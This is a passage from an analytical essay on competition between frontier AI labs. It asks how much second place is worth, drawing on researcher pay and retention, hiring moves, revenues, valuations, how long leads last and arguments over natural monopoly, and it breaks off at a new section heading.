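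This is weak evidence that Anthropic was relaxed about losing ground, because matching one offer can lead other employees to demand raises. A researcher who makes even a tiny difference to a lab's chances could be worth $100 million. But suppose a lab with 1,500 employees pays one of them that much, and the others then demand an average of $500,000 more each. Meeting those demands would bring the total cost to about $850 million. A lab desperate to win could reasonably refuse to pay that, especially if it expected most of its people to stay anyway.

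Altman made a related argument in a memo, according to Axios, predicting that Meta's contracts would cause deep cultural problems there. He had an interest in saying so, since Meta was hiring his staff. His own pay is unusual for someone leading a company in a race. Fortune reports that he has a salary of $76,000 and no equity in OpenAI, so he doesn't directly earn more if it finishes first. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders own large stakes but have pledged to give 80% of them away, though the pledges are not legally binding.

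Anthropic also tries to find out how much job candidates care about money. One applicant told Mills that an interviewer had asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Other applicants remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. A former employee said interviewers choose from suggested questions, which could explain the difference. Two former employees said the question was new, but posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, suggest interviewers were asking it in 2025.

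The question is about a company that chooses to stop, not one that loses to a rival, but it still affects how to interpret Anthropic's pay. If the interviews work, Anthropic hires people who would keep their shares despite risks that would lead others to sell, so their willingness to hold shares is weaker evidence that they expect second place to pay well. The interviews may not work very well, though, because some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching before they apply, and the answer Anthropic would prefer is easy to guess.

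## Where researchers go and who keeps them

In a winner-take-all race, staff who see their lab falling behind should leave for the leader unless their current lab pays them a great deal to stay.

The strength of this pull depends on whether staff agree with investors about who will win. Suppose investors give one lab an 80% chance of finishing first and its only rival 20%, and the labs' share prices reflect those odds. An engineer with $1 million in savings can have $4 million worth of shares in either lab. Under the logarithmic utility of the earlier pay example, the shares are worth these guaranteed sums to the engineer:

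| Engineer's estimate of the trailing lab's chance | Runner-up share (s) | Leader's shares | Trailing lab's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, like investors | 0 | $3.2m | $0.8m |
| 20%, like investors | 0.4 | $3.8m | $3.7m |
| 40% | 0 | $1.9m | $2.4m |
| 40% | 0.4 | $3.2m | $4.5m |

When second place is worth 40% of first, an engineer who agrees with investors about the labs' prospects has little reason to prefer either lab. When it is worth nothing, the trailing lab would have to offer about $260 million of its own shares to match $4 million of the leader's, so in practice it would have to pay cash. But an engineer who is much more optimistic than investors about the trailing lab prefers it in both cases, so people who join a trailing lab may do so because they think it will win.

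### Anthropic's pull before it was ahead

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The Anthropic figure covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic. Anthropic gained 8.2 engineers from OpenAI for each one it lost to OpenAI, and 10.6 from DeepMind for each one it lost to DeepMind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff*.

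SignalFire's analysis covers 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI had the most famous product and far more revenue and a much higher valuation than Anthropic. Yet OpenAI was losing engineers to Anthropic, and it kept its staff only about as well as an ordinary large technology company. We would expect the opposite if second place were worthless and staff agreed with investors about who was winning.

But the engineers who joined Anthropic may have disagreed with investors. They knew more than most people about how the labs' models were progressing, and Anthropic later caught up. If they foresaw that, their choice is consistent with any value of s. They may also have cared more about safety or working conditions than about their shares. SignalFire itself credited Anthropic's culture, which it said gave researchers unusual freedom.

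Differences in lab size also exaggerate the imbalance. Suppose a lab with 2,000 engineers and a lab with 500 each lose 4% of their engineers to the other in a year. Then 80 people move one way and 20 the other, a ratio of four to one, although engineers at both labs are equally likely to switch. OpenAI and DeepMind were both larger than Anthropic, so size must explain part of the imbalance. SignalFire acknowledged this in DeepMind's case but still called the scale of the shift striking.

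The retention figures have other weaknesses. SignalFire took them from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and often don't update. Its figure for Meta covers the whole company because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI lab separately. Anthropic was also very small in its first two years. If it hired 200 people in that time, the gap between its 80% retention rate and DeepMind's 78% would amount to four people.

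The latest edition, SignalFire (2026), has no new retention figures for individual labs. It reports that recruitment and human resources staff make up 9.2% of employees at frontier labs, a higher share than at the big technology companies. SignalFire attributes this partly to aggressive poaching.

### Arrivals and departures in 2026

More recent counts come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports its results, which appear here beside SignalFire's older retention figures:

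| Lab | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | not given |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 | 27% |

The arrivals figure for DeepMind is for the third quarter of 2026, and the others are for 2025. DeepMind's has fallen sharply from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, but the lab is still gaining people. That is hard to reconcile with a winner-take-all race unless the new arrivals expect DeepMind to catch up or value the safety of Google's shares.

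The ratio of arrivals to departures mostly measures growth. Suppose two labs each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100. One grows by 150%, so it hires 1,600 people, or 16 for every departure. The other grows by 10%, so it hires 200, or two for every departure. Both labs kept the same share of their original staff. Anthropic's ratio of 22 to 1 shows that it was expanding very fast and that plenty of people wanted to join, but it is weak evidence of how many wanted to leave.

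Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta was behind the other three labs but still attracted 50% more of these people than OpenAI did, perhaps because it could offer so much cash and easily sold stock. But Zeki also found that Mistral, a French lab well behind the frontier, was one of the main beneficiaries of DeepMind's decline in Europe, and Mistral has no advertising business to pay for such offers.

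Nolan also reports that DeepMind had a net loss of specialists in language models and in models that handle images and sound, who made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. But with two arrivals for every departure, those percentages would mean that DeepMind gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost.

Another company, People in AI, counted research scientists from LinkedIn profiles in August 2026. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026) reports that People in AI found Meta had hired 778 and lost 785 in twelve months. That was a net loss of seven, despite one of the most expensive recruiting campaigns in the industry's history.

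Many of those departures were involuntary. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some in its long-standing research unit, but spared the team with its expensive new recruits, according to Reporter.gr's *Meta*. If a third of the 600 were research scientists, they account for 200 of the 785 departures. Meta then cut 10% of its whole workforce in spring 2026, as The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports.

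People in AI also found that Anthropic's research staff had grown by about 150% in the year, and that nearly three-quarters of them had joined during that time. These figures imply a surprising number of departures. If Anthropic began with 100 researchers and ended with 250, of whom about 180 were new, only about 70 of the original 100 remained. Some of the other 30 may have stayed but changed job title, since People in AI identifies researchers by keyword. But if most of them left, Anthropic was retaining staff less well in 2026, when it was at or near the front, than in the earlier period SignalFire studied, when it was behind.

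### The researchers who moved

In June 2026, Google DeepMind lost two of its most famous researchers in one week, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind almost all modern language models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic, and two colleagues from that project soon followed. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had been working independently, joined Anthropic in May, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026).

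Shazeer and Jumper left a lab that was behind for labs that were ahead, as the winner-take-all picture predicts. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that frustration over Google's position in the race was one reason for the departures. But they chose different labs, and if s were near zero and everyone agreed who was winning, they should have gone to the same one. Both new employers were also preparing to go public, and Axios points out that their shares could rise more than those of companies already listed, which would attract people at any value of s.

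Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025*, compiled automatically from press reports, lists 50 moves between seven frontier labs from January 2025 to August 2026. Of these, 26 were to Meta, including 14 from OpenAI and 10 from DeepMind. The press covers famous people and huge offers more than quiet departures, so the list probably overstates Meta's share. Still, the largest group of well-known researchers who moved in this period went to Meta, a trailing company that was willing to pay for them.

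Several of them soon left, some for OpenAI. Andrew Tulloch, who had the largest reported package, stayed less than a year. He delayed his exit until Meta had launched its new models, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). The Wall Street Journal then reported that he was joining Anthropic (cited in *Звезду ИИ-отрасли не удержал рекордный контракт на $1,5 млрд*, 2026). He gave no public reason.

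Meta has also tried paying people to stay. In summer 2026, it offered between $400,000 and more than $1 million in extra shares to senior engineers who had resigned, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta's self-inflicted resignation-wave*. The offers above $1 million all went to people with offers from Anthropic or OpenAI. These seem to be a trailing lab's expensive attempts to keep people from joining the leaders, but after two rounds of job cuts and complaints about surveillance at work, people had many reasons to leave Meta besides its trailing position. One engineer, who was moving to Google, wanted to leave so much that they would have accepted lower pay.

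Thinking Machines comes closest to being a trailing lab that loses its researchers. It had raised about $2 billion, but four co-founders left within a year. Tulloch went to Meta, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI, and Lilian Weng reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, according to *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026). *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) gives several likely reasons: the start-up couldn't match the larger labs' cash, its shares were riskier and would take longer to sell, and it had less compute and an unclear plan for products.

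Most of these problems would affect a small company in any industry. Thinking Machines still grew to about 130 people, even though Meta hired at least seven members of its founding team, according to Tech Times' *Meta Raids $12B AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). It hired more of them from Meta than from any other employer, according to a TechCrunch review of LinkedIn profiles that 4o4 AI cites. Its chief technology officer, Soumith Chintala, had spent 11 years at Meta. People who leave Meta, which has a huge advertising business, for a start-up that is behind in AI don't seem to fear second place much, unless they expect the start-up to win.

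TensorFeed reported that all 11 of Elon Musk's co-founders at xAI had left by April 2026. In February, MyPrivacy.blog had reported that half the founding team had left. Neither is an established news outlet, but the departures fit the winner-take-all picture better than anything at DeepMind. One co-founder, Ross Nordeen, joined Anthropic. The founders may, however, have left because they disliked working for Musk, or disliked the company's later turn towards renting out its compute. Founders who leave also usually keep their vested shares, so leaving does not necessarily mean betting against the company.

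### Leaving the leaders to start again

Some of the most senior people in AI have instead left frontier labs to start their own companies. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and an employee for 27 years, left with three well-known colleagues to found Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, had already left to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. CNBC described a wider pattern of such departures in April 2026, according to a summary by AESOP Academy (2026). Former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers founded Periodic Labs, and people from Anthropic and xAI founded Humans&.

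All these companies started with no frontier model and far less compute than the labs their founders had left. If s were near zero and the founders thought the existing leaders would win, starting one would be very strange. But some of these companies are attempting something different. Ricursive Intelligence designs chips with AI, and Yann LeCun, whose departure from Meta led to AMI Labs, has long argued that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence. Founders like him think the leaders are taking the wrong approach, so they may think they are ahead themselves.

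Founders can also get rich without coming second or even third. A founder who owns 10% of a start-up worth $5 billion has a stake worth $500 million on paper, and an employee of a $1 trillion lab would need 0.05% of the company to have as much. A large company may also pay to rehire the founder. Shazeer had left Google once before to start Character.AI, and Google paid more than $2 billion to rehire him and part of his team. He then stayed less than two years. For a researcher like him, founding a trailing company is partly a way to raise what employers will pay him, and this can work even if the company fails.

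Founders and investors told CNBC that the big labs had less room for exploratory research as they hurried to release products. Nolan heard similar complaints from people who had joined DeepMind to do open-ended science. A lab that races harder may therefore lose some of the people it most needs.

### Moves that have little to do with the race

Most American AI labs are in the San Francisco Bay Area, and California courts won't enforce non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival after they leave. A researcher can resign from OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday without moving house. So we should expect a lot of movement in both directions between Californian labs, regardless of how much second place is worth.

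British law gives employees less freedom to move to a rival. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind, which is based in London, had held some departing staff to non-compete clauses for up to a year while continuing to pay them. These clauses delay the evidence that people have left, which makes DeepMind look better at keeping them than it is. Someone who decided to leave in summer 2025 might not appear at a rival until summer 2026. Part of the rush that summer may reflect decisions people made when the race looked quite different.

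Some departures are effectively takeovers. The start-up Windsurf, which made AI tools for programmers, had spent months negotiating a $3 billion sale to OpenAI. In July 2025, its chief executive, Varun Mohan, abandoned the deal and joined Google with several key employees. Jacobs, in *Silicon Valley's AI boom turns into a battle for brains*, describes how the rest of the staff gathered, many of them expecting a celebration, and learned that their payout was gone. Some were in tears. By the following Monday, another start-up, Cognition, had agreed to buy what was left and to include every employee in the proceeds.

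Google paid about $2.4 billion for a small team from Windsurf and a licence to its technology, according to 宁明亮Seerning. Counts of job moves would show only that a few people had left Windsurf for Google. At least six such deals in a little over two years were worth more than $40 billion in total. Buyers can use them to avoid the long competition reviews that a full takeover would bring, though American regulators began examining the practice in January 2026. After failing to buy their companies, Meta instead recruited Tulloch and Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*.

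Windsurf's staff were luckier than those at some other start-ups. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, about two years after Google hired its founders. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, another start-up, early investors got back 1.1 to 1.5 times what they put in, while ordinary employees' options were worth almost nothing. An engineer who has seen this has good reason to leave a trailing start-up even if second place is worth billions, because the money may go to the founders and investors.

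Researchers also leave labs for reasons of conscience. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept drawing safety researchers away from OpenAI. Those researchers would have had a reason to leave whatever the share price. But people have also resigned from Anthropic over safety, including Mrinank Sharma, its head of safeguards research, in February 2026. Jacob Coxon left in September, warning that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. When people leave a leading lab because they fear what it is building, their departures are not evidence about s, though they may well believe that V is enormous.

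Anthropic's mission may explain less of its appeal to recruits as the company has grown richer. Dario Amodei has expressed concern that new recruits are coming for the money, a source told Axios. If he is right, recent recruits are better evidence than the engineers who joined in 2023 of what people expect the company's shares to be worth.

### What researchers take with them

Movement between labs also affects competition, because senior researchers know which ideas failed, how to run very large experiments and whom to hire next. Most of this never appears in a paper. Employees may not take documents or trade secrets to a rival, but trade secrets are hard to separate from experience. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates.

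Suppose a new model earns $3 billion a month while it has no equal. A rival earns nothing until it matches the model, and then each lab earns $1.5 billion a month. Over two years, a lab with an eight-month lead would make $48 billion and its rival $24 billion, so s is 0.5. If the rival hires people who help it catch up in four months, the totals are $42 billion and $30 billion, and s rises to about 0.71. The gap between first and second place falls from $24 billion to $12 billion, so both labs have half as much to gain from being first.

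This works only if know-how flows from the leader to the followers. In 2023 and 2024, engineers took what they had learned at OpenAI to Anthropic, which was behind, and probably helped it catch up. By 2026, Anthropic was at or near the front and was still the most popular destination for people leaving DeepMind. The same flow of people would now tend to lengthen the lead and lower s. When someone leaves a lab, the colleagues who stay still know much of what that person knew, so a move usually helps the new employer more than it hurts the old one.

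Labs try to stop these leaks. DeepMind began delaying some sensitive papers by six months so that competitors couldn't benefit from them. Zeki's founder told Nolan that DeepMind's hiring and retention got worse at about the same time, and his researchers think the rules made the lab less attractive to scientists. If they are right, the delay led some of the people who knew the unpublished results to leave. A year of paid leave may work better, because much of what a researcher knew could be out of date by the time they start at a rival.

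Followers can also catch up without hiring from the leader. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* reports that Chinese open-weight models closely follow each new American frontier model, although Kahn and Goldman say Chinese labs recruit from a different pool of people. Shared staff are therefore only one reason leads have been short.

Recursive self-improvement could make hiring from rivals a less important way to catch up. A lab can now learn from a rival's failed experiments by hiring someone who ran them. If AI systems run most of the experiments and decide what to try next, fewer people will know what the leader has learned, and hiring them will do less to close the gap. Some researchers told Axios that they expect to lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of the development of new models.

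## What second place has been worth in the market

Between 2023 and 2026, investors buying shares in AI labs and customers paying for their models both changed their minds about whether OpenAI or Anthropic was ahead. Each company has spent time in second place, so the pair is useful for studying the runner-up share, s.

### Sales

The table compares what each company took in from customers over roughly the same period.

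| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Smaller figure divided by larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $1bn | $41m | 0.04 |
| 2025 | $13.1bn | $4.6bn | 0.35 |
| July–September 2026 | about $10bn | $17.0bn | 0.59 |

Verdict reports OpenAI's figures for the first two rows. The first covers the twelve months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The Indian newspaper Mint reports Anthropic's revenue for 2023, and Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's figure for 2025. For the latest quarter, Anthropic's figure comes from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), and OpenAI's comes from Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC.

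The bigger numbers in headlines are usually run rates, which multiply a recent month's revenue by twelve. At a fast-growing company, the run rate is therefore much higher than past revenue. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025 (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*), almost twice its revenue for that year. By 31 October 2026 the run rate was $81 billion, while third-quarter revenue multiplied by four was $68 billion.

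The two companies also count sales through partners differently, which makes the ratio of their revenues very uncertain. Axios reported in October 2026 that a widely quoted $70 billion run rate for OpenAI counted those sales in full, as Anthropic does, and that OpenAI's own figure was $20 billion lower. The same proportional adjustment would raise OpenAI's third-quarter revenue from $10 billion to $14 billion, and the ratio from 0.59 to about 0.83.

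The companies' losses were further apart than their sales. In the third quarter Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, or about three cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, on a measure that excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. These losses are a poor guide to what second place is worth because both companies are spending heavily on future models, and either could lose much less this year if it stopped developing its next model.

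### What investors paid

Investors care about future profits, so their valuations should be more informative than this year's losses. The next table shows their valuation of each company. The last two columns give the follower's chance of winning implied by those valuations in the unequal lottery contest described earlier.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Lower value divided by higher | Follower's chance if s = 0 | Follower's chance if s = 0.4 |
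|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | $29bn | $4.1bn | 0.14 | 27% | no answer |
| March 2025 | $300bn | $61.5bn | 0.21 | 31% | no answer |
| September–October 2025 | $500bn | $183bn | 0.37 | 38% | no answer |
| November 2025 | $500bn | $350bn | 0.70 | 46% | 33% |
| May 2026 | $852bn | $965bn | 0.88 | 48% | 44% |
| November 2026 | $1,250bn | $1,500bn | 0.83 | 48% | 42% |

The 2023 values come from contemporary press reports, and the March 2025 values from the companies' funding announcements. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) gives the values for autumn 2025. Garfinkle's *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026) gives those for May 2026, when Anthropic passed OpenAI, though OpenAI's $852 billion dates from March of that year. The November 2026 row uses Anthropic's value at its stock market listing price, counting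 staff options and restricted stock, and the latest value for OpenAI in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

When two companies are priced this closely, the ratio of their prices is almost no guide to s, the value of second place as a share of first. The ratio was 88% in May 2026, but the same prices make sense in a winner-take-all race, where second place is worth nothing, if investors thought OpenAI had a 48% chance of winning.

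In the contest model, even a follower with no hope of winning is worth s times as much as the leader, so the price ratio can't be below s. The first three rows have no answer when s is 0.4 because their price ratios are below 0.4. If we take the model literally, investors in 2023 believed that s was 0.14 or less.

But the model has only two companies, so the loser always comes second. In 2023, Google and Meta were much bigger than Anthropic, which could easily have finished fifth or gone bankrupt. If investors gave Anthropic no chance of first place and a 20% chance of second, a ratio of 0.14 would imply that s was 0.7.

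Anthropic's valuation in November 2025 looks more like a bet that it would overtake OpenAI. Anthropic was worth 76 times its 2025 revenue, while OpenAI was worth 38 times its own. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. At those rates, a company with 35% of its rival's revenue would catch up in about a year. Amodei told Fortune in December 2025 that this might be the most likely outcome. Anthropic caught up sooner, with a run rate of $47 billion in May 2026, while OpenAI had been making about $2 billion a month in March. Investors could pay a high price for the second-place company without valuing second place itself, because they expected it to be first soon.

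Prices also move too quickly to reflect a stable belief about s. Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November 2026 and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. If OpenAI was still worth $1.25 trillion, it went from being worth about 94% as much as Anthropic to 57% in just over a week. Nobody learned anything that week that would justify such a large change in the value of second place. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so part of the change may be due to an out-of-date price.

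The clearest change over the whole period was the rise in V, the value of the prize. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 (Korinek and Vipra, 2024, *Concentrating Intelligence*) and at eight times as much two years later, even though it had lost its lead in revenue.

### Companies further down the ranking

A company with little chance of winning should be a better test, because investors can't be paying much for the hope that it will come first. In 2025, they valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion and Thinking Machines at $12 billion, when neither had released a product and OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In a winner-take-all contest, those valuations would imply that the start-ups had about a 25% and a 17% chance of beating OpenAI. Few investors are likely to have been that optimistic.

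The investors may have expected a larger company to buy the start-ups to get their staff, as several had already done with other start-ups. Private investors also usually have the right to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything. An investor who puts $2 billion into a company that still has most of the cash can't lose much at first, and may agree to a generous headline price in return for that protection. The price then overstates what the whole company is worth.

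Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of language models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at about $6.5 billion each, or 1.3% of OpenAI's value a few months earlier. Both were well outside the top two, so their valuations show what roughly eighth or tenth place was worth. They also had trouble getting the best chips and sold in a market where prices were very low. DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion in October 2026, according to Nairametrics. If that bought investors a fifth of the company, DeepSeek would be worth $60 billion, about 5% of OpenAI's value, even though anyone can download its models for free.

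These prices are consistent with a market in which the top two or three companies take most of the value, though they don't show how those companies would divide it. They are too high for a market in which every company but one is worthless, unless investors were paying for possible takeovers or for small chances of an enormous prize.

### Investors who own several labs

Some of the largest investors own shares in both leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest shareholders, has committed up to $50 billion to OpenAI. Nvidia committed $30 billion to OpenAI in 2026, a few months after agreeing to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft, already a large shareholder in OpenAI, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

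Owning both labs protects an investor from picking the wrong one, and the protection is most valuable when second place is worth least. If two evenly matched labs will be worth $2 trillion between them, $10 billion invested in one becomes either $20 billion or nothing when s is zero, and either $14.3 billion or $5.7 billion when s is 0.4. Splitting the $10 billion equally between the labs returns $10 billion in every case. A cautious investor therefore has even more reason to own both if they believe the race is winner-take-all, so these investments are not a sign that investors expect both labs to do well.

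Suppliers have another reason to invest, because some of the money comes back to them. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft as part of the November 2025 deal, and OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of capacity running on Amazon's own chips. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone in the industry.

Baillie Gifford, a Scottish investment firm, put about $1.5 billion into Anthropic before it listed. Its head of private companies, Peter Singlehurst, told Reuters that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier" and that Anthropic had perhaps the best chance of "remaining at the frontier". Several companies could be at the frontier at the same time, so his view doesn't necessarily imply a low s.

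### How long leads last

If customers always bought the best model, a lab would stay in second place only until its next good release. In September 2023, the first draft of a paper by the economist Korinek and the technology researcher Vipra described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. That lead disappeared while they were still writing. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

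OpenAI had also improved its models in the meantime. Going by their scores, its newest model would have beaten the original GPT-4 about 71% of the time, so many of the 16 labs were still behind OpenAI. But the scores at the top of the ranking were very close. The first-placed model, from OpenAI, had a 55% chance of beating the second, from Google DeepMind, and a 58% chance of beating the fourth, from Anthropic. OpenAI repeatedly released an update soon after a rival took the top spot. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

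Leads were still short in late 2026. On 11 November, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. The previous best was 169, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress at that rate. Six days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. Labs choose their own release dates, though, so six days is only a rough measure of the gap between them.

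*Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), studies competition over price as well as quality. For each month, it identifies the language models that offer the best quality available at their price. These models form the frontier. Suppose one model scores 90 and costs $10, another scores 60 and costs 50 cents, and a third scores 55 and costs $1. The first two are on the frontier, and the third isn't, because the second is both better and cheaper.

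By this measure, the number of developers that reached the frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and they typically stayed there for only a few months. The number of companies making such models for tasks like reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, prices adjusted for quality fell by almost 80%. The OECD measured quality with scores that combine common industry tests, and price by what developers pay per token, a small chunk of text.

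The rise from two to eight overstates how many labs compete for first place. A company can reach the OECD's frontier with a cheap and fairly weak model, so some of the eight may be far behind the best. The tests may also not measure qualities that customers will pay for, such as reliability on long tasks.

Customers can spend more even when prices fall by 80%, because AI agents, as the OECD points out, use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. If an agent uses ten times as many tokens at a fifth of the price, the bill doubles. This helps explain how Anthropic's revenue could grow so fast while prices were falling sharply. The OECD's 80% figure is smaller than the 97% fall that Morningstar reported over a shorter period, so the size of the fall depends on which models and prices one counts.

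### Whether customers follow the best model

A technical lead is worth more if customers stay after it has gone. Korinek and Vipra noted that OpenAI was still well ahead in users and revenue in late 2024, when its models were only slightly better than its rivals'. But business customers did eventually move, and OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in 2025, when Anthropic had 32% and Google 20%, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). By that measure, second place was worth 0.78 times as much as first, and third place 0.63 times as much, ratios similar to those in cloud computing. The figures call for some caution because they match a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

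The order may have changed again since then. In September 2026, Reuters cited Ramp, an expenses company, as reporting that GPT-6 Astra accounted for about 13% of Ramp customers' AI spending and Claude Fable for about 8%. These figures cover single models, and each company sells several.

Consumers seem more loyal than businesses, or perhaps just less interested in switching. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in March 2026 that ChatGPT got six times as many visits as its nearest competitor, and that people spent four times as long on it. That would put s between about 0.17 and 0.25, far lower than among businesses. Her comparison is between AI apps, so it may leave out people who use AI inside other products, such as Google Search. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, so a large lead in visits is worth less than it sounds. Still, the contrast with businesses supports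 Satya Nadella's view that consumer markets are more likely to have a single winner.

Businesses behave differently partly because they can use several models at once. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% of their companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. A company might send difficult programming to one model, simple questions to a cheaper one and confidential work to a model running on its own computers. If every customer spent 60% of its model budget on the best model and 30% on the second-best, s would be 0.5, even though they all agreed which was best.

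Customers can also use this freedom to buy less from both leaders. In a Capgemini study, 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year because AI was exceeding their budgets. According to Reuters, Meta is one of Anthropic's largest customers and has been trying to use Claude less as its own models improve. If customers move their easier work to free models, the leaders will be left competing for the hardest tasks, where being slightly better may matter much more.

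### Why the market might still tip

Economists have worried about concentration in AI for reasons that don't depend on which company is ahead. Korinek and Vipra describe large economies of scale, which arise because a company pays to train a model once and can then sell it to any number of customers. Suppose training costs $10 billion and serving each customer costs $100 a year. One company could train a model and serve 100 million customers for a year for $20 billion, whereas two companies with 50 million customers each would spend a combined $30 billion. An industry in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than two is called a natural monopoly.

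If the two companies sold identical models, they would keep undercutting each other until the price approached $100, and neither would recover its training costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market of 2024 was close to it. Eventually one company might give up, which would make second place worth nothing and leave the other company free to raise its price.

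Korinek and Vipra were also concerned about tipping, where a small advantage keeps growing and quickly moves the market towards a single supplier. A lab with more users collects more data about what they want, which could improve its models and attract more users. A lab that sells through its own cloud service or phone software could also make rivals harder to reach.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), written by a philosopher and a law professor and published by the Minnesota Law Review, rejects most of this argument. It argues that training costs don't protect the leader because followers can copy its achievements cheaply. Each gain in capability takes a multiple of the computing that the last one took. If the multiple were ten, a lab one step behind would need only a tenth as much computing as the leader. Better methods developed in the meantime would reduce its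 costs further. The paper gives the example of DeepSeek's V3 model, which followed OpenAI's GPT-4o at a much lower cost.

Goldstein and Salib also think user data matters less than it did. Labs now improve their models mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. A lab needs engineers to build good practice problems, and having a billion users doesn't help much with that. They say these developments came after earlier studies, including a 2024 RAND study by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk of whether AI models meet the conditions for a natural monopoly.

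Their argument is stronger against a permanent monopoly than for a valuable second place. They imagine a future in which AI companies have huge revenues but very thin profit margins. In that future, even first place wouldn't be very profitable.

Cheap followers could even hurt the runner-up more than the leader, because a runner-up that falls further behind will soon be competing with free products. Suppose the best free model is four months behind the leader, and customers pay in proportion to how far ahead of it a model is. A runner-up one month behind the leader is three months ahead of the free model, so s is 0.75. If it slips to three months behind, it is only one month ahead of the free model and s falls to 0.25, although it may be spending almost as much on training as the leader.

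The OECD found real competition among model developers but thought concentration was likely to increase, partly because a few companies control the supply of chips and cloud services. It also warned that leading developers could sell their most capable models only to selected customers, and that self-improving AI could make a lead last.

Followers benefit when leaders sell their best models to everyone. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms. That is around $2 billion of its $33 billion in revenue over nine months. Mint thinks these customers probably include other labs training models on Claude's answers. If the leaders kept their best models to themselves, followers would lose this way of catching up, and free models might fall further behind.

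### Faster progress at the front

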